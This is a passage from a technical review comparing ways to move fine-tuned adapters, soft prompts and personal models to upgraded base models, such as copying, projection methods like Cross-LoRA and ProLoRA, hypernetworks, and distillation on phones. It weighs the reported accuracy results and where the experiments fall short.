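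Copying an adapter directly between related base models consistently worked better than more elaborate conversion methods. This fits the view that a refreshed model keeps the old model's internal coordinates. When the two models' coordinates are already nearly the same, estimating a translation between them mostly adds error. The success of any transfer depended on how similar the two base models' weights were, so the finding does not extend to unrelated models.

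The multiple-choice skill held up fairly well after copying, but translation quality dropped substantially. A multiple-choice question requires one choice among a few options, and the model still answers correctly if the right option keeps the highest score, even if copying shifts all the scores. For example, if the right option leads by two units and the copying error changes that lead by one, the answer stays the same.

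A model writes a translation one token at a time, choosing each from its whole vocabulary. If the copying error changed 1% of the model's choices, it would lose at most about one answer in a hundred on a multiple-choice test. In a translation of 40 tokens, the chance that no token changes is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the translations would differ somewhere. Some of those differences would be harmless synonyms, but each new token depends on the ones before it, so a bad choice early in a sentence can also spoil what follows.

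Copying did best on GSM8K, which looks like a counterexample because the model has to write out an answer. Lenient scoring explains part of this. Khan and colleagues found that the models did very poorly under exact matching, so they only checked whether the right number appeared in the output. The written steps can therefore change from one model to the next without affecting the score, as long as the final number is correct, whereas a translation test scores all the wording.

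*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper that introduced ProLoRA, reports more directly conflicting results. Most of its tests concern image generators, but two involve text: E2E NLG, in which the model writes a sentence expressing a set of structured facts, and SamSum, in which it summarizes a chat conversation. On the text tests, both directly copied and converted adapters scored close to adapters trained on the target model.

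The two findings could both be right, since the models and tasks differ. E2E NLG and SamSum are also scored with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases an output shares with a reference written by a person. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still name the wrong speaker. Closeness to a trained adapter is a form of retention, so it means little if the trained adapter barely improved the model. The translation result deserves more weight as a warning, because good averages on yes-or-no questions don't help someone who relies on a fine-tune for writing.

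### Answers that change from right to wrong

Accuracy figures like those in the table also put only loose limits on how many individual answers an upgrade breaks. Suppose that the old specialised model is right on a share a of the test items and the upgraded one on a share b. The share f of items that went from right to wrong then satisfies

max(0, a − b) ≤ f ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

Mistral's old adapter scored 91.0% on BoolQ with the old base model and 90.2% with the upgraded one, a net loss of 0.8 points. By the formula, the upgrade could have changed anywhere from 0.8% to 9.8% of the answers from right to wrong, because newly correct answers may have offset some of the losses. Khan and colleagues' accuracy tables don't contain enough information to narrow this range.

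In the work that led to MUSCLE, Echterhoff and colleagues compared answers item by item and found that fine-tuned adapters produce negative flips, where a previously correct answer becomes wrong, when developers update the base model. They argued that these flips force users to rethink what they can trust the system to do.

They trained a separate adapter for the task on each version of the base model, so the flips they counted come from the change of model and not from a mismatched adapter. Copying an old adapter adds further errors. In Chen and colleagues' film-tagging test, though, retraining produced about three quarters as many flips as copying, so much of what a user notices after an upgrade would happen even with a good new adapter.

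MUSCLE reduces negative flips by training a "compatibility adapter" for the new model, using labelled examples and distillation. On the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method cut negative flips by up to 40%. Unlike copying the old adapter, it needs both labelled data and a training run.

### Deciding whether to copy

Copying an adapter takes seconds, so a user can try it and test the result on labelled examples. Without labels, the user can run the old model with its adapter and the new model with the copied adapter on the same inputs and count how often their answers differ. If they differ on 3% of the inputs, copying broke at most 3% of the answers, because every answer that went from right to wrong is a disagreement. A high rate of disagreement doesn't show that copying failed, since many of the changed answers could be improvements. The check works best for tasks with fixed answers,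 because two good translations of the same sentence often differ.

Predicting the outcome from the weights would take even less work, since transfer depends on how similar the old and new weights are. In their review of related work, Chen and colleagues describe EdgeTune, a 2026 system for phones and other small devices that uses such a test to decide whether to reuse an adapter or retune it on stored labels. The test assumes that the old and new weight tables have comparable shapes, which limits it to refreshes and similar upgrades. Two other methods in the review, Trans-PEFT and CAR-LoRA, train the adapter to tolerate later changes to the base model. They can help only users who plan for the next upgrade before fine-tuning the current model.

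If the copied adapter fails the test, the old specialised model may still be useful for labelling training data. UpgradeBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chen and Zhang, follows specialised models through successive generations of Qwen. A separate group, Chen and colleagues, says it shows that training the new model on stored inputs relabelled by the old one can come close to retraining with the correct answers.

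## Experiments that convert an adapter for a different model

An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B does not load on Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B, because Qwen's layers exchange lists of 1,536 numbers and LLaMA's exchange lists of 3,072. Conversion methods compute a new adapter of the right size without training the skill from scratch. Some translate the finished adapter using the weights of both models. Others store the skill in a form that isn't tied to a particular model and generate an adapter from it for each base model.

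### Translating an adapter with Cross-LoRA

In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to translate adapters that needs no training or data. It handles each weight table separately, in three steps.

The method begins with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the old model's table and of its counterpart in the new model. An SVD rewrites a table as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of V is an input direction, and the matching column of U is the output direction it maps to. Σ lists the strength of each of these links, from strongest to weakest, and Xia and colleagues keep only the 320 strongest.

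The next step looks for matrices that turn the old model's directions into the new model's. With s for the source (old) model and t for the target (new) one, these are

P_U = argmin ‖P·U_s − U_t‖² and P_V = argmin ‖P·V_s − V_t‖²

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so each P makes the leftover difference as small as possible. The aligned directions are Ũ = P_U·U_s and Ṽ = P_V·V_s. Finally, the method projects the old update onto them:

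ΔW_t = Ũ (Ũᵀ ΔW_s Ṽ) Ṽᵀ

The alignment step fits perfectly for any two models. The columns of U_s are perpendicular and have length one, so P = U_t·U_sᵀ maps U_s exactly onto U_t. P pairs the old table's directions with the new table's in order of strength. The perfect fit is therefore not evidence that paired directions do the same job in their models.

The last equation, as printed, also has a problem with sizes. It multiplies Ũᵀ, which has the new model's width, by ΔW_s, which has the old model's, and this works only if the widths are equal. In that case, since Ũ equals U_t, the equation copies the old update and deletes whatever lies outside the new table's 320 strongest directions. A version that suits different widths would be

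ΔW_t = U_t (U_sᵀ ΔW_s V_s) V_tᵀ

This describes the update in terms of the old table's links and rebuilds it from the new table's links.

The two-unit networks from earlier show the difference. In Model A, the stronger link (strength 2) runs from x2 to unit 2, and the weaker one (strength 1) runs from x1 to unit 1. Model B has the same two links, but they end at the opposite units. Fine-tuning Model A strengthened its weaker link. Rebuilding that edit in Model B correctly puts it in row 2, where it strengthens the link from x1 to unit 2. The printed equation keeps both directions and deletes nothing, so it wrongly leaves the edit in row 1.

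Rebuilding works here because the two networks have the same links with the same strengths. Models from separate training runs are not guaranteed to match in this way, so the seventh-strongest link in one model's table may be unrelated to the seventh-strongest in another's.

### The dispute over what Cross-LoRA recovers

Xia and colleagues tested their method on LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used four multiple-choice tests: the two ARC science tests, OpenBookQA, which also covers school science, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. A conversion took just under six minutes on a V100, an older data-centre chip. The table shows percentage accuracies averaged from the four models' individual results.

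| Task | No adapter | Converted adapter | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| HellaSwag | 54.8 | 54.9 | 56.2 |
| All four | 72.0 | 72.5 | 72.9 |

The converted adapters reach 99.5% of the trained adapters' accuracy, but the bare models reach 98.8% with no adapter, so a conversion method had very little accuracy to lose. The converted adapters recover 57% of the accuracy gained by training, calculated from unrounded figures. Nearly 80% of the converted adapters' gain comes from two of the sixteen results, ARC-Challenge on Gemma-2-2B and on LLaMA-3.2-3B. The largest gain from training was 4.4 points, for LLaMA on HellaSwag, where the converted adapter gained 0.1 points.

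(The paper's own averages are different. Xia and colleagues give relative gains over the bare models of 0.85% for converted adapters and 0.98% for trained ones. Their sixteen results average 0.67% and 1.32%.)

In Ramp Labs' test on Qwen3-8B, training added about 13 points. Cross-LoRA had 86% retention but recovered only 14% of that gain. Its retention was within the 85–95% range reported for CAST, another conversion method, so a method can match published retention figures while transferring little of the skill.

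Neither group's test was fully fair. Ramp Labs wrote its own code for its rival's method, and that version aligned the two models' activations, whereas the original uses only their weights. Xia and colleagues seem to have trained their comparison adapters lightly. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of Ramp Labs' rate, for at most 600 steps, and three of the sixteen trained adapters made the model worse. When an adapter has learned little, a conversion method has little to transfer, and the adapter's performance is easy to match.

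The results also depend on which model the adapter comes from. Averaged over three of the tasks, adapters converted to LLaMA-3.2-3B raised its accuracy by 1.66% when they came from Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it by 0.20% when they came from Qwen2.5-3B, which is closer to it in size. Xia and colleagues attribute such differences to the models' layer widths and attention heads, but differences this small may be chance when training itself adds only a point. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines* found that plain copying beat Cross-LoRA between closely related models.

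### Projection in image generators

Some of the strongest results for translating finished adapters come from image generators. Users of these models train adapters to draw in a particular style or to depict a particular object. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, made their adapters easier to move by restricting what training can change. A LoRA-X update has the form

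ΔW = U ΔΣ Vᵀ

U and V hold the 320 strongest directions of the base table and stay fixed. Training adjusts only ΔΣ, a list of 320 numbers that strengthen or weaken links the base model already has. The complete adapter is 0.16 MB, compared with 34 MB for an ordinary rank-32 LoRA on the same model.

To move the adapter, the method computes

ΔΣ_new = U_tᵀ U_s ΔΣ V_sᵀ V_t

The product U_tᵀU_s gives the overlap between every new output direction and every old one. Each change therefore goes to the new directions that resemble the old one, regardless of how they rank by strength. The method skips layers where the overlap is too small.

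Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved adapters from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to a pruned version of it and to RealVis v3.0, and from the larger SDXL to SSD-1B and RealVisXL v3.0. All the new models are variants of the old ones. They scored the pictures with HPSv2, an automatic measure of image quality and fit to the prompt. For a fiery blue style on the pruned model, the converted adapter scored 0.307 and one trained directly on that model scored 0.296. The score of an ordinary rank-32 LoRA fell from 0.315 to 0.247 when it was converted by the same projection.

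For this kind of adapter, one of their control experiments used the same calculation as the version of Cross-LoRA's equation for different widths. It left out the overlaps and applied each strength change to the new direction with the same rank, and the score dropped from 0.307 to 0.124. Matching by rank thus did badly even between a model and its own pruned version.

HPSv2 detects broken pictures better than it detects a missing style. For an origami style, SSD-1B scored 0.271 with no adapter and 0.244 with one trained on that model, so learning the style lowered the score. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, the ProLoRA paper from the same laboratory, therefore also measures how much the converted adapter's pictures differ in style from those of an adapter trained on the new model.

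ProLoRA converts ordinary LoRAs, so the owner need not have planned for the move. It splits the old update into the part in the old table's subspace (the directions that table uses) and the part in its null space (the directions it ignores). It then projects each part onto the matching space of the new table and adds the results. It does this only for pairs of tables whose similarity is at least 0.8. These are the distances for the origami style when moved from SDXL to SSD-1B.

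| Adapter on SSD-1B | Distance from a trained adapter's style |
|---|---|
| None | 0.239 |
| Copied, with layers matched by similarity | 0.166 |
| Converted, without the null-space part | 0.134 |
| Converted with ProLoRA | 0.025 |

ProLoRA closed about 90% of the gap, and copying closed about 30%. The null-space part mattered a lot, which may explain why ordinary LoRAs did badly when Farhadzadeh and colleagues projected them onto the subspace alone.

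The gap was smaller for adapters that teach a model one particular object, such as someone's dog or backpack. On a measure of how closely the pictures resemble the object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter and 0.539 with one trained on that model. ProLoRA reached 0.501, recovering 80% of the gain, and copying reached 0.475, recovering 66%.

These results seem to contradict the finding that copying beats conversion between related language models. The difference is probably due to how the models are related. SSD-1B is a smaller model distilled from SDXL, so the two don't have the same set of tables, and someone has to decide which old table goes where. A refreshed language model keeps every table in its place. Projection is useful only when the structure has changed, and it still depends on the models having a common ancestor. Farhadzadeh and colleagues used the overlaps to calculate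 a transfer cost between 0 and 1. It was below 0.5 between variants of the same model and higher between the Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL families. They left transfer between families to future research.

Errors can also accumulate over several conversions. Converting an adapter from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to the pruned model through RealVis, instead of directly, raised the distance for the origami style from 0.0025 to 0.0045. For two other styles, the extra conversion made almost no difference.

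An owner who still has the training data can also shorten retraining by starting from a converted adapter. On SSD-1B, 250 training steps starting from ProLoRA's output gave about the same resemblance to the object as 1,000 steps from a random start.

### Matching layers and attention heads with LoRASuite

LoRASuite always includes that final training. It first matches old layers to new ones using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. It then pairs attention heads by the cosine similarity of their weights, converts the adapter's updates with a matrix computed from the two models' weights, and briefly fine-tunes the result on the new model. The LoRASuite paper reports that this beat full retraining on maths tasks by an average of 1.4 points for MiniCPM models and 6.6 points for Qwen models. As with the copied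 adapter on GSM8K, the most likely explanation is that the full retraining did not reach the best result it could have.

In an outside test, Chen and colleagues wrote their own implementation from the paper's equations and used it to convert film-tagging adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Before fine-tuning, the converted adapters did worse than Phi-4-mini with no adapter.

The cause was the size of the updates. The conversion multiplies each head's update by weight tables from both models, which stretch it, whereas a rotation would preserve its length. The query, key and value updates grew by factors of 5 to 61, with the largest growth in the first layer, so a change meant as a small correction could overwhelm the base model. The test used one pair of models and a reimplementation, so the original code may behave better, but an owner who relied on the published equations would have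 got this result.

### Storing a task as a short code

All of these methods start from an adapter expressed in one model's coordinates and must estimate what each coordinate corresponds to in another model. PorTAL, Ramp Labs' own method, avoids this step by learning the skill on several models at once. It has three components.

Each task has its own task latent, a list of 256 numbers that is learned in training and not tied to any particular model. The 14-task experiment has 14 task latents.

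The decoder core is a small hypernetwork, meaning a neural network that produces weights for another network. It turns a latent into an adapter, layer by layer. Its inputs are the task latent and 32 numbers that identify the layer, and the latent also scales and shifts the values inside the core. The core produces two thin tables, Â and B̂, in a width that is the same for every model.

The alignment is the only component specific to one base model. It contains the numbers that identify each layer and, for each kind of adapted table, two matrices that stretch the standard tables to the model's own dimensions:

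A = Â · P_in and B = P_out · B̂

The result is an ordinary LoRA, which the system adds to the frozen base model as usual.

Ramp Labs trained all three components together on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B to make the correct answers more probable, using up to 2,000 labelled examples for each of the 14 multiple-choice tasks. Because a latent has to work on both models, it can't depend on the coordinates of either. Ramp Labs also had to balance the two models' influence, since otherwise the smaller one dominated the latents.

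Ramp Labs ported the skills to a new base model by freezing the latents and the core and training only a new alignment, for five passes over labelled examples of the same tasks. The accuracies below are averages over all 14 tasks.

| New base | No adapter | PorTAL | Adapter trained on the new base | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 98% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.595 | 0.767 | 0.778 | 94% |

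The Gemma result is the more striking one, because Ramp Labs had trained the latents and core only on Qwen models.

Porting also needed less data. With about 500 examples per task, PorTAL reached the same accuracy on Qwen3-8B as separately trained adapters did with about 1,000. Running the frozen base model takes up most of the computation in training, so half the data means about half the computation.

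The two comparisons use different scoring rules. For the table, Ramp Labs kept each method's best epoch (pass over the data) as judged on held-out questions, which favours methods whose scores happened to peak. The data comparison used the last epoch. With that rule and 2,000 examples per task, the trained adapters dropped to 0.762 and PorTAL led with 0.769. PorTAL is therefore about level with fresh training on average, but the 98% is less precise than it looks.

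The average hides weak results on some tasks. Ten of the 14 tasks recovered roughly 80–110% of the lift, but OpenBookQA recovered about 42%, WinoGrande 57% and HellaSwag 61%. Ramp Labs thinks the tasks compete for influence over the shared core during training and the most unusual ones lose. Doubling the rank of the generated adapters only changed which task lost out. A company that depends on one skill would therefore have to test that skill rather than rely on the average.

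It is harder to tell how much of the skill the frozen components carried. Ramp Labs trains the new alignment on labelled examples of the same tasks it is tested on, so the alignment can learn part of each task itself. Its training data also combines examples from all 14 tasks (up to 500 per task, or 7,000 in total), and related tasks such as ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge can help each other, whereas each separately trained adapter is trained only on its own task. Some of the reduction in data needed may therefore come from combining the tasks and not from the earlier models. Refitting the alignment with the latents and core set to random values would be a useful control, but Ramp Labs reported no such run.

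Every PorTAL refit used all 14 tasks, so it is untested whether an alignment works for a task it wasn't fitted to. The most valuable test would be to learn a fifteenth task's latent on the old models, fit the alignment for the new model to the other 14 tasks, and check whether the two produce a working adapter for the fifteenth. If they did, each new base model would need only one alignment for any number of skills, and most of those skills would need no new labels. For now, PorTAL needs labelled data for every task on every new base model.

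The evidence comes from a company's own website, all the tasks are multiple-choice, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. Ramp Labs lists larger tasks and tasks that involve writing as future work.

### Generating adapters from documents

In *Internalizer* (2026), Devine, Ryan and colleagues at the company Interval tested a similar division into shared and model-specific parts on a much larger model. They built a hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter, so that a model can use the document without having it in the prompt.

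The frozen base model first processes the document in chunks of up to 512 tokens. The hypernetwork compresses the activations from every layer and turns each chunk into a rank-16 block of adapter weights. It then joins these blocks with one block that is the same for every document. A 4,096-token document makes eight chunks and gets an adapter of rank 144.

Most of the hypernetwork is a shared trunk that works with any base model. Only its input and output layers, which hold no more than about a tenth of its parameters, are specific to one model. Two design choices make this sharing possible. The trunk identifies a base model's layers by relative depth, so it treats the middle layers of a 24-layer model and a 93-layer model alike. The adapters also attach only to the feed-forward parts, because attention designs differ too much between models.

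Devine and colleagues first trained the trunk on five open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, where each training step takes little compute. They then ported it to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open Chinese model with 284 billion parameters. The port took about three days on 64 Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 4,600 chip-hours.

In their test, the model predicts each token of a document it has never seen, using only the adapter and the correct text up to that point. Over documents of up to 4,096 tokens, it ranked the right token first 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. The adapter removed about 59% of the errors. Accuracy depended strongly on document length, as the percentages below show.

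| Document length (tokens) | PDF documents: adapter / bare model | Old books: adapter / bare model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.1 / 67.8 | 88.0 / 68.8 |
| 1,024 | 87.3 / 65.7 | 80.9 / 62.9 |
| 4,096 | 82.0 / 64.6 | 74.1 / 60.0 |
| 8,192 | 69.0 / 66.2 | 59.3 / 59.0 |
| 16,384 | 25.4 / 67.6 | 22.0 / 59.2 |

Training never went beyond 4,096 tokens. The adapter hardly helped at 8,192 tokens, and at 16,384 it ruined the model's performance. The books were also unlike the training documents, which all came from PDF files, and the adapter's advantage on the books was smaller at every length up to 8,192 tokens.

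A separate experiment on 64-token documents tested whether the trunk carries over. Devine and colleagues froze the trunk and trained only new entrance and exit layers for DeepSeek, and the system passed 90% accuracy. A hypernetwork trained from scratch on DeepSeek had not exceeded 75% after the same number of steps. This is better evidence for a model-independent component than PorTAL's average, because the control shows how accurate the system gets without the earlier training. However, the documents were very short, and for the main result they retrained the trunk too.

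The ability to turn documents into adapters carries over to the new model here, but an adapter for a particular document does not. The hypernetwork has to read the document again through the new base model, so the owner must have kept the text. The three days of training are needed only once per base model, and each further document then takes a single pass. The reconstruction test measures stored text, so it provides little evidence about skills. Devine and colleagues have not yet tested whether the adapters let a model answer questions about a document or follow its instructions.

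### Translating learned prompts

Some systems personalise a model without changing its weights by training a soft prompt, a list of numbers placed before the user's text and treated as if it were the activations of a word. Thousands of users can then share one model, each with their own soft prompt. Like an adapter, a soft prompt depends on its base model, because its numbers have meaning only in that model's coordinates.

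Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, trained a single network, PUMA, to translate each user's old prompt into one for the new model. They trained it on users' past behaviour and kept both the new model and the old prompts fixed.

The data came from 30,287 people who rated films and television on Amazon, 32,850 who rated businesses on Yelp, and 50,000 readers of a news service. In the main test, the prompts moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. The root mean square error, which weighs large misses more heavily, in predicting an Amazon rating of one to five stars was 0.944 on the old model, 0.941 after retraining every prompt on the new model, and 0.914 after translation. Translation also beat retraining on the Yelp and news data.

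If translated prompts score higher than retrained ones, the translator must add something that the old prompts did not contain. The translator has 88 million parameters and learns from all users' ratings, while retraining fits each user's prompt to an average of about 39 Amazon ratings. The translator has probably learned a lot about how people rate films in general. That is useful to the company, but it means the score can't measure how much of each person's taste carried over to the new model.

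PUMA, however, addresses whether one translator can serve skills it was not trained on, which PorTAL's experiments leave open. Zhao and colleagues sort the old prompts into clusters, divide each cluster by how varied the users' ratings are, and train the translator on a sample from the resulting groups. On the Amazon data, training on 2,000 users took 0.48 hours, compared with 24 hours for retraining all 30,287 prompts. The other 28,000 users need no training of their own. They report that the method cuts training time by up to 98%, with accuracy equal to or better than retraining. But all of these users share one task and differ only in their preferences, so the results give little evidence about whether a translator that works on prompts for film ratings would also work on prompts for tax law.

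### Preparing an adapter for later changes

Adapter conversion happens after an upgrade. A few methods prepare for the change beforehand.

Trans-PEFT (2025) builds on the observation that continued pretraining changes the knowledge in a model's feed-forward layers more than the patterns in its attention layers. During fine-tuning, it randomly blocks some of the feed-forward layers' output so that the adapter relies less on knowledge that a later update may change.

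*CAR-LoRA* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) varies the whole base model instead, mainly to make an adapter that works on compressed copies of a model, like those a phone might run. At each stage of training, the researchers pick a form of compression at random, such as storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits or removing rows and columns, and train the adapter on that version. On GSM8K, a school maths test, an ordinary adapter for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 38.9% to 21.9% when they compressed everything to 8 bits. The CAR-LoRA adapter scored 38.4%.

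Khan and colleagues tested upgrades by training the base model further on four instruction collections in turn and applying the same adapter after each. Accuracy on one question-answering test stayed between 68.2% and 68.8%. They say an ordinary adapter got steadily worse. But elsewhere in the paper they call robustness to such updates an inherent property of LoRA adapters that needs no special training, so it is unclear how much the method adds here. The experiment used the same kind of simulated updates as their earlier copying experiments.

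For one task on Mistral-7B, training the CAR-LoRA adapter took 170 GPU-hours, compared with about 44 for an ordinary adapter. The extra training time is recovered if the adapter replaces four ordinary ones, whether for four devices or, if its robustness to updates holds, for four versions of the model. CAR-LoRA doesn't help an adapter carry over to a new model generation, because compression doesn't change the vocabulary or the widths of the tables that remain.

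Portable Reward Tuning, which Chijiwa and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the base model's weights alone and keeps the skill in a separate small model. This reward model gives each possible output y a score r(x, y) for the input x, and the combined system chooses according to

p(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ )

The constant λ sets how much weight the scores get. Suppose a new base model gives a film a 70% chance of the tag "violence" and a 30% chance of "dark comedy", and the reward model's score multiplies the chance of "dark comedy" by four. The products are 0.7 and 1.2, which rescale to 37% and 63%. Replacing the base model changes only p_base, so the owner can keep the same reward model without converting anything.

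The reward model has to run alongside the base model for every token. The two must also share a vocabulary or set of labels, because the formula multiplies their values entry by entry. A film tagger with 15 fixed labels could move to any new model this way, but a skill that involves writing text could not move from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, because those models number their tokens differently.

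## Experiments that teach the new model from the old one

Distillation trains the new model, the student, using only the answers of the old one, the teacher. The two can have different layers and vocabularies, because both can still read a film description and reply "dark comedy". Nobody has to work out how the coordinates inside one model correspond to those inside the other.

An adapter determines the old model's behaviour on every prompt, but each recorded answer shows that behaviour on only one. How much of a skill transfers therefore depends on which prompts the teacher answers and how much of each answer the student is trained on.

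### Comparing answers across two vocabularies

Standard distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every token, which requires a shared vocabulary. Heirloom, the phone system by Chen and colleagues, compares only the task's labels. For a film x, it takes the score z that a model gives to the first token of each of the 15 tags and rescales the scores into probabilities:

p(ℓ | x) = exp z(ℓ) / Σ exp z(ℓ′)

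Here ℓ is one tag, and the sum runs over all 15. Each model looks up the tags in its own vocabulary, so both produce 15 probabilities in the same order, and training lowers the divergence KL(p_T ‖ p_S) between the two sets. If the teacher gives three tags 60%, 35% and 5%, and the student gives them 30%, 60% and 10%, the divergence is 0.19. If training moves the student to 55%, 40% and 5%, it falls to about 0.005.

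The method needs the labels to start with different tokens. Chen and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini puts a separate space token before any digit, so ratings from one to five all begin with the same token. For these ratings, Heirloom compares the digits that follow the space.

Writing a headline or a summary involves no fixed list of labels, so the student usually learns through sequence-level distillation, in which the teacher writes an answer and the student trains to produce the same text in its own tokens. This works easily between models with different vocabularies, but the text leaves out the alternatives that the teacher nearly chose. In film tagging, which has a fixed list of 15 tags, training on only the teacher's top choice gave accuracies 1.8 to 3.3 points lower than training on all 15 probabilities.

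Universal logit distillation tries to recover some of that information for written answers. At each position, it sorts both models' next-token probabilities from largest to smallest and compares them by rank, regardless of which words they belong to. This tells the student how certain the teacher was, but it treats a teacher that is 70% sure of "storm" and a student that is 70% sure of "election" as matching. When Chen and colleagues added this objective to text distillation for headlines, scores changed only slightly, within the margin of error.

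### On-policy distillation

In sequence-level distillation, the student practises only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, and one odd word early on can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the practice answers. The teacher then grades each token by the probability it would have given that token at that point. The usual objective is the divergence with the two models swapped:

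KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = E[ log p_S(y) − log p_T(y) ]

E is the average over answers y that the student writes. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the total. Swapping the models also changes which errors are penalized most. With the teacher first, the student gets a large penalty for neglecting an answer that the teacher often gives, whereas with the student first, the large penalty is for writing something the teacher would almost never write.

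On-policy grading is harder to use for an upgrade. The student's text changes as it learns, so the teacher has to stay available throughout training. Grading token by token also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. If their vocabularies differ, the teacher can still read the student's answer in its own tokens and score the whole text, but one score per answer is much less informative than one per token. Heirloom and the other transfer methods below all train on recorded teacher answers, so their results don't show whether on-policy distillation would carry more of a skill to a new generation.

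### Moving a personal adapter on a phone

Chen and colleagues assume that a phone has the old base model, the new base model, the user's personal adapter, and an adapter that the phone's maker trained for the same task on public examples.

Heirloom works in two phases because the two base models may not fit in memory together. First, the phone runs the old base with the personal adapter once over a set of prompts and saves the outputs. For film tags, these take 30 bytes per film. The phone then unloads the old base, loads the new one, and trains a new adapter to match the saved outputs, starting from the vendor's adapter.

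If the phone kept the descriptions of the user's films but deleted the tags, up to 128 of those descriptions serve as the prompts. If it kept neither, the maker can supply 512 public descriptions, or the new base model can write 512 descriptions, each to fit a given tag or pair of tags.

The phone has no tags, so it can't use accuracy to decide when to stop training. Heirloom instead sets aside a fifth of the prompts, trains on the rest, and measures the new model's divergence from the teacher on the reserved prompts after 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes. It then trains a fresh adapter on all the prompts for the number of passes that gave the lowest divergence.

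The main test used 19 people from LaMP, a public benchmark of personal histories, each with 92 to 251 tagged films. The personal adapters trained on three quarters of each person's films, and the test used the remaining quarter. The quarters rotated so that every film was in the test once. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-4-mini |
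|---|---|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New base, vendor's adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Heirloom, stored descriptions | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Heirloom, public descriptions | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Heirloom, self-written descriptions | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| New base, retrained from the user's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

Users who got only the vendor's adapter lost 12 to 15 points. With stored descriptions, Heirloom ended 1.9 points above the old model on the first upgrade, 0.6 above on the second and 0.3 below on the third. It was at most 1.7 points behind retraining. Heirloom recovered 88% to 97% of the gain from retraining, measured from the vendor's adapter instead of the bare base. Public descriptions recovered 78% to 85%.

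These averages are uncertain because they come from 19 users. For the second upgrade, the 95% interval for Heirloom's gap to retraining runs from 3.8 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Retraining did this well only after a search over learning rates and training lengths. With the settings that had produced the original personal adapters, it scored 2.3 to 5.1 points below the old model and did worse than Heirloom on all three upgrades.

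Chen and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the user's own adapter by repeating the distillation with the same stored descriptions but with the old base and the vendor's adapter as the teacher. The resulting model's accuracy was 10.6 to 15.0 points below that of the old personal model, so the prompts and extra training achieved little without the personal teacher.

Stored film descriptions work better than public ones because the personal adapter trained on those same films, so the teacher can reproduce most of the user's tags. This limits the result, since distilling from the stored descriptions is close to retraining on the tags. The privacy benefit is also smaller than it sounds, because deleting the tags doesn't remove them from the adapter. Chen and colleagues note that attackers can still try to work out from an adapter which records it trained on.

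On the refresh from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Heirloom lost 0.8 points with stored descriptions, while copying the old adapter lost 7.2. Distillation scored 5.1 points lower when it started from the copied adapter than when it started from the vendor's adapter. Starting from the old weights didn't help in the move to Phi-4-mini either. An adapter converted with the LoRASuite equations scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new base model alone, and fine-tuning it on up to 100 tagged films raised it only to 26.2%. The same fine-tuning starting from the vendor's adapter reached 57.7%.

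### Longer histories and written answers

A film tagger trained on fewer than 200 examples is a small skill, and 128 stored prompts cover nearly all of it for most users. Chen and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts the star rating a person gave a product from the text of their review. Each of the 100 users had 450 training reviews. On the 4B upgrade, the old model scored 73.8%, and the new base with the vendor's adapter scored 64.0%.

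With 128 stored reviews, Heirloom reached 72.9% accuracy, and 67 of the 100 users ended below their old accuracy. Retraining on the same 128 reviews with their labels reached 73.8%, so the missing labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points at that size. With all 450 reviews, Heirloom reached 74.5%, compared with 75.1% for retraining on the full labelled history. Using 128 reviews instead of 450 lowered Heirloom's accuracy by 1.6 points, so the number of reviews mattered more here than the labels.

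Writing headlines was harder for the models. For ten users, they wrote a headline for each article, which was scored from 0 to 100 on how much of its wording matched the user's own headline. All the scores are low, as expected when an article can have many good headlines.

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 12.66 | 13.41 |
| New base, vendor's adapter | 11.07 | 12.11 |
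| Heirloom, up to 512 stored articles | 12.31 | 13.63 |
| New base, retrained on the user's headlines | 13.11 | 14.62 |

Distillation performed about as well as the old model, while retraining improved on it and beat distillation for nine of the ten users on each upgrade. Retraining used up to 1,000 articles per user and Heirloom at most 512, which may account for part of the gap. The rest is probably because distillation trained on headlines the old model wrote, which are a poorer guide to a user's style than the user's own headlines.

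### What it costs on the phone

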